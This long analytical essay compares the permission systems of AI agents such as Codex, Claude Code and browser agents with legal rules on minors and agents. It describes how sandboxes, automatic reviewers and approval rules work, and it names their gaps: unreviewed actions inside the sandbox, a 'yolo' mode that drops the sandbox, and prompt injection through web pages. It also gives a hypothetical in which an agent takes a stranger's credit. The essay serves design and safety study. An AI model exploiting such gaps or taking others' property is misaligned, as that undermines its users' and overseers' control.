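Codex relies more on limiting where actions can have an effect than on judging each action. OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, says that Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions enforced by the operating system. A separate approval setting determines when Codex must ask to go beyond those restrictions. By default, it can read files, make edits and run commands in the working folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

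Codex recommends these defaults only for folders under version control, where software keeps earlier versions of the files. For other folders it recommends read-only access. This approach takes account of reversibility without requiring Codex to determine whether each edit can be undone, because it lets the agent edit freely in places where most edits are reversible. Even in version-controlled folders, certain subfolders stay read-only, including those that hold the version history and Codex's own configuration.

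Codex restricts the agent further when it runs on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's. Passwords and keys that the user has supplied are available while the software sets up the task, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The agent then has no network access unless the user has turned it on. This setup needs no permission rule about sending passwords to strangers, because the agent doesn't have the passwords or, by default, a connection.

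Users can make Codex ask for approval more or less often. Under the strictest setting, Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. Under the loosest, it never asks, but it still works within the sandbox, so an action that needs more access fails. A separate option, also called "yolo", removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI advises against using it.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that can review most of Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, which normally go to the user. The reviewer looks for four dangers: private data going to untrusted places, searches for passwords and keys, lasting damage to security, and destruction that may be irreversible. It also rates each action's risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer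 always rejects critical-risk ones.

Under this approach, the user's authorisation matters mainly for high-risk actions, where a mistake would be serious but the user might have a good reason. Low-risk actions need no evidence that the user asked for them, and a request isn't enough to allow a critical action.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer sees the results of tool calls and the updates the agent showed the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. It could therefore confirm that job abc123 was on the user's list. But it is also exposed to the contents of any malicious web page the agent reads. Anthropic chose to avoid that danger by accepting a less informed classifier.

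Codex also stops a task sooner, ending the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one more attempt at a particular refused action. The reviewer checks this attempt too, taking the user's approval into account, but may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

The sandbox's weakness is that nobody reviews actions inside it. A command that ruins a week's unsaved work needs no approval if the files are in a folder the agent is allowed to change, while a harmless request to an unfamiliar website does. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer only evaluates requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and advises users to adjust the boundary if harmless requests keep triggering reviews.

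OpenAI's staff use a version of this with three outcomes. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks those the company doesn't want it to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The approval category contains destinations the company hasn't yet decided whether to allow. A single decision can move a website out of that category, whereas a minor's sale of a bicycle stays in the middle category however many the child has sold.

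### Labels on tools

Both coding agents can use other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol. The permission software may have no information about such a tool beyond its description, so the protocol lets the tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to affect the outside world.

These labels would make sorting easy if the software could rely on them, but each label comes from the same source as the tool it describes. A careless developer might mark a tool as read-only when it also empties the bin, and a dishonest one might do so on purpose. A developer's warning that a tool is dangerous is therefore worth taking seriously, while a claim that it is safe needs some checking.

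OpenAI's Codex requires approval for any call to a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. The more cautious label takes precedence, so the worst result of a conflict is an unnecessary question. Claude Code has a similar label that makes a tool always require an answer from the user, even if an allow rule covers it.

Codex can request approval for outside tools that declare side effects, but a tool that doesn't declare its side effects doesn't trigger this request. Users can guard against this by configuring a tool to require approval whatever its label, and Claude Code lets organisations do the same for tools that connect to outside services. This is slower than trusting the label, but it leaves the decision to someone on the user's side who would suffer from a mistake.

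### Agents that use a browser or desktop

An agent that operates a web browser can do almost anything a person can do on a website, and the software often has only a screenshot and a request to click somewhere. OpenAI gives developers of such agents a list of actions and the kind of consent each one needs.

At the strictest level, the user has to take over. OpenAI requires this for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a barrier such as a paywall or a browser's security warning. The action isn't blocked, and the agent can do the work leading up to it, but the user must carry out the step itself rather than just approve it.

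For a longer list of actions, the agent must get confirmation immediately before acting, even if the user approved the action at the start. The list includes deleting data, changing who has access to an account, installing newly downloaded software, making a payment, taking actions related to medical care, and sending or posting anything on the user's behalf. For a third group, explicit approval in the original request is enough. This group includes logging in to a site, passing an age check, uploading or renaming files, and sharing sensitive data for the purpose the user agreed to. Without clear approval, the agent must ask at the time.

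Under these rules, the household assistant could search the mailbox and check the calendar without asking, but would need approval before emailing the heating engineer and again before paying the $60 deposit. It couldn't request both approvals at the start, because OpenAI's suggested instructions let an agent group risky actions into one confirmation only if they are imminent and well defined, and the date and deposit aren't known until the engineer replies. Two requests for one appointment seem tolerable, but an assistant that sent forty emails a day would have to ask forty times.

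The order of the list is hard to explain by reversibility alone. Unsubscribing from notifications always requires confirmation, although the user could subscribe again in a minute, while uploading a file needs only prior approval, even though nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Several of the stricter items involve the agent acting towards outsiders in the user's name, but this doesn't fully explain the order either, since logging in does too. The list seems to reflect accumulated experience of what upsets people more than a single principle, which isn't necessarily a fault.

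OpenAI also defines some actions more broadly than a user might expect. It counts typing sensitive information into a web form as sending it, even before anyone submits the form, and it treats visiting a web address that contains the information the same way. An agent that waits until the final click to ask for approval might therefore have already sent the information.

Only the user can give permission under these rules. An instruction to continue on a web page doesn't count, even if it is marked urgent or appears to come from someone in charge. If the page appears to contain a prompt injection, the agent should stop and ask the user what to do. OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software as well as in the model's instructions, because a model's request to act isn't the user's consent. This is especially important when the agent writes a program to control the browser,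 because a single approved program could click a hundred buttons. The check has to apply to each action the program takes.

OpenAI has also stated the principle more generally. Its 2025 *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier browser agent, sorts actions by how severely they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Buying the wrong shoes, for example, would be inconvenient but not disastrous, yet the policy still required safeguards for completing a purchase. The test in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (July 2026) is whether an action may be difficult to undo or may create a financial, legal, account or other commitment. The commitment criterion is fairly close to the German test of whether an act adds to a minor's duties.

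When OpenAI's Codex operates programs on a desktop, its requests to use an app go directly to the user, even if an automatic reviewer is handling everything else.

### Which properties decide

These companies mention reversibility most readily, but none relies on it alone. The table lists the main tests in each system.

| Property | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex | OpenAI's browser and desktop rules |
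|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Blocks permanent destruction of files that existed before the session | Recommends read-only access to folders without version control | Require confirmation before deleting data |
| Size of impact | Blocks mass deletions and changes that reach beyond the resource the user named | Rates the risk of requests that go to the reviewer, from low to critical | Require confirmation for payments and medical care, with no minimum amount |
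| Place of effect | Trusts the working folder and places on the user's list | Confines edits to the working folder and turns the network off | Restrict the agent to approved sites and control what it sends to outsiders |
| What the user authorised | Lets a specific request clear most blocks | Requires sufficient authorisation for high-risk actions under automatic review | Accept prior approval for some actions but not others |

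Current systems rely heavily on where an action takes effect, probably because this is the easiest criterion to check. An operating system can determine whether a file is in a particular folder without a model having to judge what the file is worth. The size of the effect is harder to assess because the number of files is a poor guide to the harm, and deleting one file may be worse than deleting a thousand.

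None of these systems uses the expected benefit of an action to decide whether it may run. Auto mode allows some actions that match a prohibition, such as installing software the project already requires, because they are harmless. Reading files is also allowed without approval because it can't change anything. Benefit does matter in the decision to offer auto mode at all, since Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, but the classifier doesn't estimate the benefit of each command.

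Claude Code treats the user's request as settling whether an action is worthwhile. If a programmer asks for a force push to a named branch, the classifier checks whether the request covers the action, not whether overwriting the history is a good idea. A guardian under the Majalla would have to consider that too, but Claude Code's user may approve a bad idea without a reason.

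## Does sorting by benefit and harm give the same answers as current systems?

A permission system could sort actions the same way as the three-way rule even if nobody designed it around benefit and harm. Testing this requires a version of the rule adapted to software, a list of ordinary actions, and products with published permission rules.

### A version of the rule for agents

In this version, the user's assets take the place of the child's estate. An action is purely beneficial if actions of its type never give up an asset, take on a duty, disclose anything or destroy anything. An action is purely harmful if it does only these things and brings the user nothing in return. All other actions are mixed.

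Sorting an agent's actions this way goes further than the law, which sorts only legal acts. Deleting a folder or leaking a password is a factual act, like breaking a vase, and such acts account for much of the damage an agent can do. The agent version also treats neutral actions, such as reading, as beneficial, because otherwise the agent would need permission to look anything up.

"Type" also needs a definition, since the same tool call could be described as a purchase, a refundable purchase, or a refundable purchase of a kettle. Here the terms of a deal are part of its type, because they determine which duties the user takes on. Circumstances of the particular case are not, such as a good price, as with the child's bicycle, or a saved copy of a file.

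Suppose the household assistant wants to take twelve actions. Three are purely beneficial: reading a web page, reading the inbox and installing a free software package. Opening a web page reveals the user's network address to the site, but that is a smaller burden than land tax, which German judges disregarded as too slight to matter. The free package resembles a gift, but it passes the German test only if its installer collects no personal data and its licence imposes no duties. Brunold's "free" phone app failed that test because its user gave up personal data.

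Deleting a folder that has no backup and donating €100 are purely harmful. The other seven actions are mixed. Buying an item for €40 and selling a laptop above its market price are ordinary exchanges. A free trial that later charges obliges the user to pay unless somebody cancels in time. An email to a client discloses whatever it contains. Accepting a calendar invitation tells the organiser where the user will be and commits the user, at least socially, to attending. Editing a file removes old text as well as adding new text, even if the file has a version history.

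Collecting a refund is the most debatable of the seven, because the user notices only the money arriving. It counts as mixed under the prevailing German view, which holds that a creditor who receives payment gives up a claim. A lawyer who rejects that view would let the assistant collect refunds on its own.

### The twelve actions in three products

Most of these errands happen in a browser, so browser agents make the fairest comparison. OpenAI's *Computer use* sets out the company's consent levels for developers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a browser extension whose user can allow all actions on a chosen website. Even on that website, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Claude may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, whatever the user has allowed.

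Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that asks for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits forms or schedules events. The user may have to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google says the product aims to apply these safeguards but does not guarantee them.

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a company's general criteria because the company does not name the action. The verdicts in the Anthropic column apply when the user has allowed all actions on the website.

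| Action | Three-way rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page | Run | Run* | Run* | Run* |
| Read the inbox | Run | Run* | Run* | Run* |
| Accept a calendar invitation | Ask | Ask* | Run* | Ask |
| Start a free trial that later charges | Ask | Ask* | Block | User takes over |
| Collect a refund | Ask | Ask* | Block* | Ask* |
| Install a free software package | Run | Ask | Ask* | Not stated |
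| Edit a file that has version history | Ask | Run* | Run* | Ask |
| Email a client | Ask | Ask | Run* | Ask |
| Buy an item for €40 | Ask | Ask | Block | User takes over |
| Sell a laptop above market price | Ask | Ask | Block | User takes over |
| Delete a folder with no backup | Block | Ask | Block | Ask* |
| Donate €100 | Block | Ask | Block | User takes over |

If a step that the user must carry out counts as a decision left to a person, the rule agrees with OpenAI on eight of the twelve actions and with Google on nine of the eleven that Google's criteria cover. It agrees with Anthropic on only four, but Anthropic also agrees with OpenAI on only four and with Google on two. All three companies give the same verdict only on reading, so there is no settled practice to compare the rule with.

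These counts are rough because nearly half the product verdicts are inferred and a different dozen actions would give different totals. The reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the totals.

### Why the verdicts differ

The rule is most clearly wrong about the free package. It classes the package as costing the user nothing, but once installed, the package may be able to do whatever the user can do on that computer. OpenAI therefore requires confirmation before an agent installs or runs newly downloaded software, regardless of price. Accepting a program differs from a minor's accepting a gift because it also lets someone else's instructions run on the computer. The answers to the four questions about assets, duties, disclosure and destruction are correct for the installation but don't cover what the program does afterward.

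The rule is probably too strict for the file edit. The version history keeps the old text, so asking about every edit would waste the user's time. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting actions into five classes by whether someone can undo them. By default, an agent may take an action that has no effect, and may take a restorable one if it notifies the user afterwards. It needs approval or a pre-approved budget for an action whose effects someone can make good at a known cost, and approval each time for one that is hard to recover from. It never takes an irreversible action on its own. An edit with a usable history would normally be restorable, so the agent could make it and then tell the user.

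A defender of the three-way rule could reply that "editing a file with version history" is a harmless type of action. That would fix this case, but others would need their own exceptions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the same trade-off for approval systems that sort by reversibility and impact. The system stops safe actions if the classes are too coarse, but keeping them up to date becomes a burden if they are too fine. German courts handled this with a short closed list of exceptions, which is probably the right model for software too.

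The rule voids the donation, but OpenAI treats it like any other payment and asks for approval, and Google has the user complete it. The law voids a child's gift partly because the guardian who would approve it might not be acting in the child's interest. Here the person approving the donation owns the money, so OpenAI and Google have the better answer unless there is some other reason to distrust the user's approval. They also leave deleting the folder to the user, presumably because people sometimes want to delete things.

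Anthropic treats the donation and the deletion as the rule would, but for different reasons. It bars the extension from making any payment, including the €40 purchase, even though the user gets something for the money. The three-way rule gives no reason to treat that purchase as void. More likely, Anthropic considers payments through a browser too risky to delegate for now.

The email shows the opposite difference, with the three-way rule stricter than Anthropic's guide. On a website where the user has allowed all actions, the guide does not specifically require Claude to ask before sending an ordinary message, though Claude must still ask before entering potentially sensitive information. Anthropic does advise users to stay close to work that involves "messages sent as you". The three-way rule requires approval for every email because sending one discloses something. OpenAI and Google also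 require approval for every email.

On the laptop, the rule and all three products disregard the good price.

### The case for the rule

The four questions are about what an action does, so the software can answer them without estimating how likely the action is to go wrong. To classify the free trial, it needs to find out whether the user will owe money later, but not how likely the user is to forget to cancel. Estimates of that likelihood are hard to check, and a model's output might sound confident even when the estimate is slightly wrong.

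The rule also lets a user predict that the assistant will ask before every purchase and never before reading an email. The user can then plan around the questions, for instance by leaving the assistant to research boilers overnight and approving the order at breakfast.

Designers can also get some of that predictability by sorting actions by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies each action by its effect on the world outside the agent. It treats the share of a task's work that is reversible as a structural property, determined by the tools and known before the agent starts. Both approaches therefore sort actions by type, and the advantage of the three-way rule is that its types are based on possible benefit and harm.

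A test for reversibility alone can miss new obligations. It might let an agent start a free trial because the user can cancel, but the user then pays if nobody remembers to. Current products usually catch trials indirectly, because signing up tends to involve creating an account or accepting terms of service. A one-click trial on an existing account might involve neither, but it would still create a duty to pay.

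*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows or refuses an agent's actions based only on reversibility. For each tool that changes something, the researchers recorded which other tools could reverse or compensate for it. Before the agent acts, the software searches these records for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.8. Signing up for a subscription could pass easily if there is a matching cancellation tool. Kang and colleagues note that the score measures how recoverable an action is, not whether it is safe or the user authorised it.

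Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. Average task scores rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations. The gate raised scores for four of the six models on airline tasks but lowered them for five on shop tasks, where Qwen3.5 27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure only completed work, so the gate may have prevented some harm that they don't show. But it refused actions outright where a person could have said whether the customer wanted them. The three-way rule includes the option of asking for confirmation. Kang and colleagues also built a version of the gate that does this, but they report no comparative scores for it.

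Finally, the three-way rule justifies blocking an action unconditionally when honest judgement could never favour it, which is also why a guardian cannot approve a child's gift. Reversibility gives no such reason. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, deleting a folder with no backup is irreversible, and so is emailing a client, because the client can't be made to forget the email. An agent may do either only if a person explicitly authorises it. The three-way rule separates them because the email may bring in business, while the deletion, judged by type, brings no benefit. This difference matters in practice because an assistant that could never send email would be of little use.

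This argument depends on the label "purely harmful" being accurate. It works for an agent that sends the user's savings to a stranger, but it works poorly for one that deletes duplicate photographs, because deleting them can also help the user.

### How well do people and models label consequences?

Any permission system that sorts actions by their consequences needs a person or software to recognise what an action will do. The largest study of this for browser agents is *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025). Its trained annotators explored 193 websites in 22 subject areas, spending up to an hour on each looking for actions that change something. They labelled an action safe if its effects were trivial and easily undone, low-risk if its effects were minor, reversible and confined to the user, and high-risk if its effects were significant or irreversible, or if it might affect others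 or carry legal, financial or ethical risks.

For example, logging out counted as low-risk and sending an email as high-risk. Annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and they could revise its label after seeing the result. Three professional reviewers then checked the data. The finished dataset has 4,939 labelled actions.

Zheng and colleagues then gave models the web page, the proposed action and the definitions. General-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged under 60% accuracy. Most also caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions, though GPT-4o mini caught nearly 80% in two of the tests, but with lower overall accuracy. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate overall but tended to underestimate how risky the high-risk actions were.

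Training on the data raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It caught only 67% on kinds of website that were missing from its training. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% unacceptable for financial or legal actions, because one risky action in twenty would go unnoticed. Their models are several generations old by late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current classifier can do.

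The kinds of error models made will probably persist longer than the exact percentages. Models often labelled a "Checkout" button high-risk, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. They also misjudged intermediate steps in a passport application, where only submitting the form has serious consequences. Under the three-way rule, a classifier would not have to estimate how bad a purchase would be, but it would still have to identify which click makes the purchase.

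Models do better when they are told what to look for. In *SafeAgent* (2025), a model was given information about the risk in each simulated scenario and judged whether an agent's actions were unsafe. Its labels were 95% accurate against the majority vote of three human annotators. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with *WebGuard*, but the result is mildly encouraging for the three-way rule, which would give a classifier four specific losses to look for instead of a general idea of risk.

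People who understand the tools can also disagree about how to label them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools, with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and reached a rating for 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. One author's review of AI suggestions is weak evidence of how often independent experts would agree, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change before someone reversed it, and who would be able to reverse it.

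The labels that tool providers supply could not replace Waghmare and Sufi's own draft labels. The two sets could be compared for 481 tools, and they implied different classes for 118 of them. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether an agent had to ask for permission. Neither set is known to be right.

Nobody in these studies sorted actions by the three-way rule, so its supposed simplicity is untested. The rule would probably produce disagreements of its own. Two careful people could differ over whether a calendar invitation creates a duty or whether collecting a refund gives anything up, and the software would need one answer. An easy test would be to have several people separately answer the four questions about the same actions and see how often they agree.

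### Size, likelihood and reversibility

Because the rule sorts actions by type, it puts a €40 purchase and a €40,000 purchase in the same category. For the same reason, it blocks a €1 donation but allows, with approval, the sale of a house.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including how many people a mistake could affect, how sensitive its data are, how far it can act without supervision, and whether its actions are reversible. A top score on any one dimension puts the whole agent in the highest risk tier, so good scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger. The household assistant would be in that tier just because it can carry out payments. That may be a fair warning to whoever deploys it, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may accept Thursday's invitation. The three-way rule is more useful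 for that decision, though it considers far fewer factors.

We can roughly estimate how often a rule that ignores likelihood would interrupt an agent. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tasks by an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how often different policies would have interrupted it. Under one policy, the agent had to ask before every action that changed something. This is close to the three-way rule, since nearly every action except reading is mixed or harmful. Over 1,209 tasks without any attack, the agent would have asked 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per task. It had originally completed 770 of these tasks successfully, and only 118 of those would have gone through without a question.

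A policy that asked only about the most severe actions would have asked 1,087 times and left 312 of those tasks uninterrupted. But in 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible, it would have stopped nine of those actions, against 18 for the policy that asked about every change. Adding severity to the rule therefore reduces the number of questions, but some of the questions it removes are useful. The replay can't measure how many people would have refused when asked.

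Leaving out reversibility is harder to defend, because designers can often change how reversible an action is. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish writes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, from committed ones, such as payments and final submissions. They point out that a person's approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. A safer design may therefore be to have the agent prepare an action and leave the final step until later.

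The three-way rule encourages this in some cases. A draft email in the user's own mailbox discloses nothing and gives nothing up, so the assistant can write many drafts without asking, and the user can read them before any are sent. The rule makes no similar exception for actions that can be undone through a version history or a refundable ticket. A designer could add one by moving reversible actions out of the middle category, but would then have to establish that they are reversible.

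Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, databases and browsers, and the results depended on circumstances that can't be determined from an action's name. When a colleague had changed a file after the agent's edit, restoring the whole earlier version erased the colleague's work every time. Removing only the agent's change preserved the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the software had to leave the file as it was for a person to resolve.

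Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a formatted text editor, the text was lost in all three. A system that allows reversible actions without approval would therefore have to check, before each one, that a complete copy exists and that the agent can restore it. Before undoing an action, it would also have to check whether someone else has built on the result.

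## Whose benefit and whose harm should count?

The three-way rule protects a child's assets from the child's inexperience, but the household assistant spends its user's money. The law has separate rules for people, including children, who handle someone else's property.

### Minors who act for other people

A ten-year-old buying $20 of flour for herself would normally need her guardian's approval under the Majalla, but she needs no one's approval to buy it for a neighbour who gives her the money. Article 1458 in the *Ottoman Civil Code* lets a discerning minor act as an agent even without permission to trade on her own account, and the rights under the contract go to her principal, the person for whom she acts. Section 165 of the German civil code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's version, similarly provides that an agent's limited capacity does not make the agent's acts less effective.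 Section 164 makes what the agent agrees within her authority directly binding on the principal.

Neither code classifies the errand as beneficial, harmful or mixed. A ten-year-old cannot give away her own toy, even if her guardian agrees. But under the Majalla, an adult can appoint the same ten-year-old as an agent to make a gift, provided she makes it in the adult's name.

The errand puts none of the child's own property at risk, and German law protects her even if she goes beyond her instructions. An adult who makes a contract in someone else's name without authority normally has to perform it or pay damages if that person refuses to ratify it. Section 179 exempts a minor, unless she acted with her parents' approval. The neighbour chose to send a child, so he or she bears the risk of a bad purchase.

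The Majalla applies the three-way rule again when the minor is the principal. Under article 1457, she normally needs her guardian's approval to have someone sell her bicycle, even if she picks an experienced adult. The rule therefore depends on who owns the property, not on who acts, so it does not cover an AI agent working for an adult. Designers who want to use the rule for such an agent need a new justification.

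### Comparing the roles

| Role | Minor with a guardian | AI agent with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The minor | The AI agent |
| Owner of the assets | The minor | The user |
| Approver | The guardian | The user |
| Person protected | The minor | The user |

A guardian has to decide whether a sale is good for the child, while an adult user only has to decide whether they want it. The user may sell a laptop to a friend for half its value, overpay a struggling local shop, or bet $60 on a horse. An assistant that refused these requests for the user's own good would be treating an adult like a child, even though a guardian who approved any of them for a child would be doing the job badly.

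The difference in roles also affects acts that can only add to the estate. A child who accepts a gift has decided that she wants it, but when an assistant accepts a gift for its user, the user hasn't made that decision. Most people would welcome a free night in a hotel, but a judge would not if the hotel's owner had a case in her court.

### Protecting the user from the agent

A defender of the rule can reply that it works equally well with a new purpose. The permission system protects a user from the assistant's poor judgement, much as a guardian protects a child from the child's own. In both cases an unreliable actor could reduce somebody's estate, so it makes sense to allow actions that cannot reduce it and check those that might.

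Much of the rule still applies after this change. Judging a bargain is just as hard for software when the money belongs to the user, so there is still good reason to sort actions by type. Users are also in some ways better approvers than guardians, because they know their own wishes and have no motive to cheat themselves, whereas the law had to allow for greedy guardians.

But the reason for asking is different. A guardian reviews a child's sale because the guardian understands bargains better than the child. The assistant may know more than the user about what heating engineers charge, but the user knows what they want. The assistant should therefore ask when the user's wishes are unclear, which isn't always when an action risks a loss. Paying a deposit is a mixed act, but if the user has written "pay the $60 deposit", there is nothing left to ask. If an estranged brother offers to write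 off an old loan, the assistant should certainly ask before accepting, even though accepting costs the user nothing.

When owners approve their own agents' actions, the case for making some acts void weakens most, because it rested partly on the danger of a dishonest guardian. That danger returns when someone else does the approving. An employee who approves an agent's use of company money must act in the company's interest, much as a guardian must act in the child's, but could be careless or dishonest. The company therefore has good reason to forbid some actions even if an employee approves them, as it can through centrally managed deny rules in Claude Code. A woman who runs an assistant on her elderly father's accounts is in a similar position to the employee. The legal rule fits these arrangements better than it fits an adult managing their own household.

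### When the user gains and a stranger loses

Even with its new purpose, the rule counts benefit and harm to only one person. Suppose the user asks the assistant to lower the boiler bill. In the mailbox, the assistant finds an email that the heating company meant for another customer with the same surname. The email contains a code for a $60 credit, which the assistant applies to its user's account. The user gains the $60 that the other customer loses.

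The user has given up no asset, disclosed nothing and lost no files. Unless the software accounts for the duty the user may now have to repay the money, it will classify the action as purely beneficial and let it run. Accounting for the duty hardly helps, because the software will then classify the action as mixed and ask the user for approval, and the user profits by approving.

The law avoids this result because other rules protect strangers. Article 1510 of the Majalla makes an instruction effective only for the instructor's own property. In its example, one man tells another to throw goods into the sea, and the second man does so knowing they belong to somebody else. The second man must compensate the owner, while the first owes nothing unless he used compulsion. A permission system could usefully adopt the principle that a user's approval doesn't extend to other people's property, but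 adopting the compensation rule too would be a mistake because an AI agent has no money.

The Majalla's rule that minors must pay for the damage they do has the same drawback. Under article 916, payment can wait if the minor has nothing, and the guardian does not have to pay instead. The delay is reasonable when a child caused the damage and will probably earn money one day, but a victim of an AI agent would wait forever.

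Article 164 of Egypt's Civil Code, Law No. 131 of 1948, makes people liable for wrongful acts they commit with discernment. Article 173 also makes anyone with a duty to supervise a minor liable for the harm the minor wrongfully causes, even if the minor lacks discernment, so the victim has someone else to sue. Supervisors can escape liability by proving that they supervised properly or that proper care would not have prevented the harm. During school hours the duty passes to the teacher.

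Article 173 would probably make the household assistant's user its supervisor, though it is unclear what proper supervision means when an assistant makes hundreds of tool calls a day. Article 178 avoids that question by making anyone in charge of mechanical equipment liable for the harm it causes, unless they prove an outside cause beyond their control. Egyptian courts would have to decide whether software counts as mechanical equipment.

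These rules compensate people after they are harmed, whereas Article 964 of the Majalla, the source of the ignorant physician example, aims to prevent the harm by stopping the physician from practising. He remains free to deal with his own property. Because the restriction covers a whole activity, nobody has to assess each treatment. Software designers can do the same by withholding a tool altogether. For instance, a designer who worries that an assistant will defame people can give it no means of posting in public.

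A permission system can't treat every loss to a stranger as harm. If the assistant buys the last cheap train ticket, somebody else has to pay more. Article 965 of the Majalla forbids restraining a trader merely because competitors complain that he is ruining them. Under article 924, a person is liable for indirect damage only if the act was wrongful. Someone who digs a well in the public highway without permission must pay if an animal falls in, but someone who digs one on his own land owes nothing.

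Egypt's article 5 goes further and makes the use of a right unlawful if the benefit sought is disproportionate to the harm to others. An assistant might book six heating engineers and cancel five the night before, at no charge to the user. The user would save a little trouble, and five people would lose an afternoon's work. Article 5 requires comparing the size of one person's benefit with the size of another's harm, which is the kind of judgement the three-way rule was meant to spare people.

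Software could at least check whether an action uses or changes something that belongs to someone other than the user. That check would catch the case of the other customer's credit but miss the case of the five engineers. It resembles Claude Code's test of whether the agent is about to delete a colleague's job.

### Asking whether the agent had authority

Under agency law, the test is whether an action falls within the authority the principal gave. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by Deven Desai, who teaches business law, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, explains how the test works in the United States. Authority includes what the principal told the agent to do. Because no instruction covers everything, it also includes implied authority, which is whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal has consented to.

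In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no price limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds a $100 limit to the example. The assistant may then reasonably choose a $95 service over a $75 one, but an assistant who spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50 personally.

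Under the Majalla's rules for agents, benefit to the principal counts for little unless the agent is doing what the principal asked. An agent who is told to buy a ram and buys a sheep has bought it for himself, however good the bargain. If the principal asks for a certain house at 10,000 piastres, the agent can bind him to a lower price but not to a higher one. When an instruction isn't specific, custom and circumstances determine what it covers. "Milk" means the kind that people in the district usually use, and an agent buying a horse for someone who hires out horses may not buy an Arab horse costing 20,000 piastres.

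German law treats a contract made without authority much like one made by a minor. Under section 177, the contract binds the principal only if the principal ratifies it. The authority test can therefore also determine when software runs an action and when it asks first, but the test depends on what the user wanted rather than what the user could lose.

For the household assistant, this often gives better answers. The assistant may donate €100 or delete a folder if the user told it to. It may not browse the user's medical letters while looking for a boiler invoice, even though the user loses nothing if it reads them. It also may not use the other customer's credit, since nobody could reasonably take "get the bill down" as permission to spend a stranger's money. Even explicit permission from the user would be invalid, because, as Riedl and Desai write, the principal's authority "never supersedes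 the law".

The test is much harder to apply when the user has said little. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It is unclear whether the agent may use any platform it likes, how often it should seek consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. A court could settle these questions afterwards, but permissions must be set before the agent acts.

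Under the Majalla, some instructions are too vague to create any authority. An agent told only to buy cloth, with no kind or price, is not validly appointed unless the principal leaves the choice to him. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* similarly calls for research into when software agents should ask about a task's scope at the start and when they should seek confirmation before acting. It also recommends that agents explain their plans before taking irreversible actions, so the user can add, say, a price limit.

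The three-way rule could help here as a guide to what users probably want when they haven't said. They would usually allow an action that can't harm them and want to be asked about one that could. A clear instruction would override either presumption. The rule would still be wrong about the estranged brother's loan, but a presumption doesn't have to be right every time, and the user could correct it with a sentence.

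### Doubts about the comparison with legal agents

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, but they do not want courts to apply it directly to software. The law disciplines human agents through their fear of lawsuits, lost pay and prosecution, and software has no such fear. On the other hand, designers can make software report to its user with little room for disobedience, whereas a human agent can easily keep quiet. Kolt also finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

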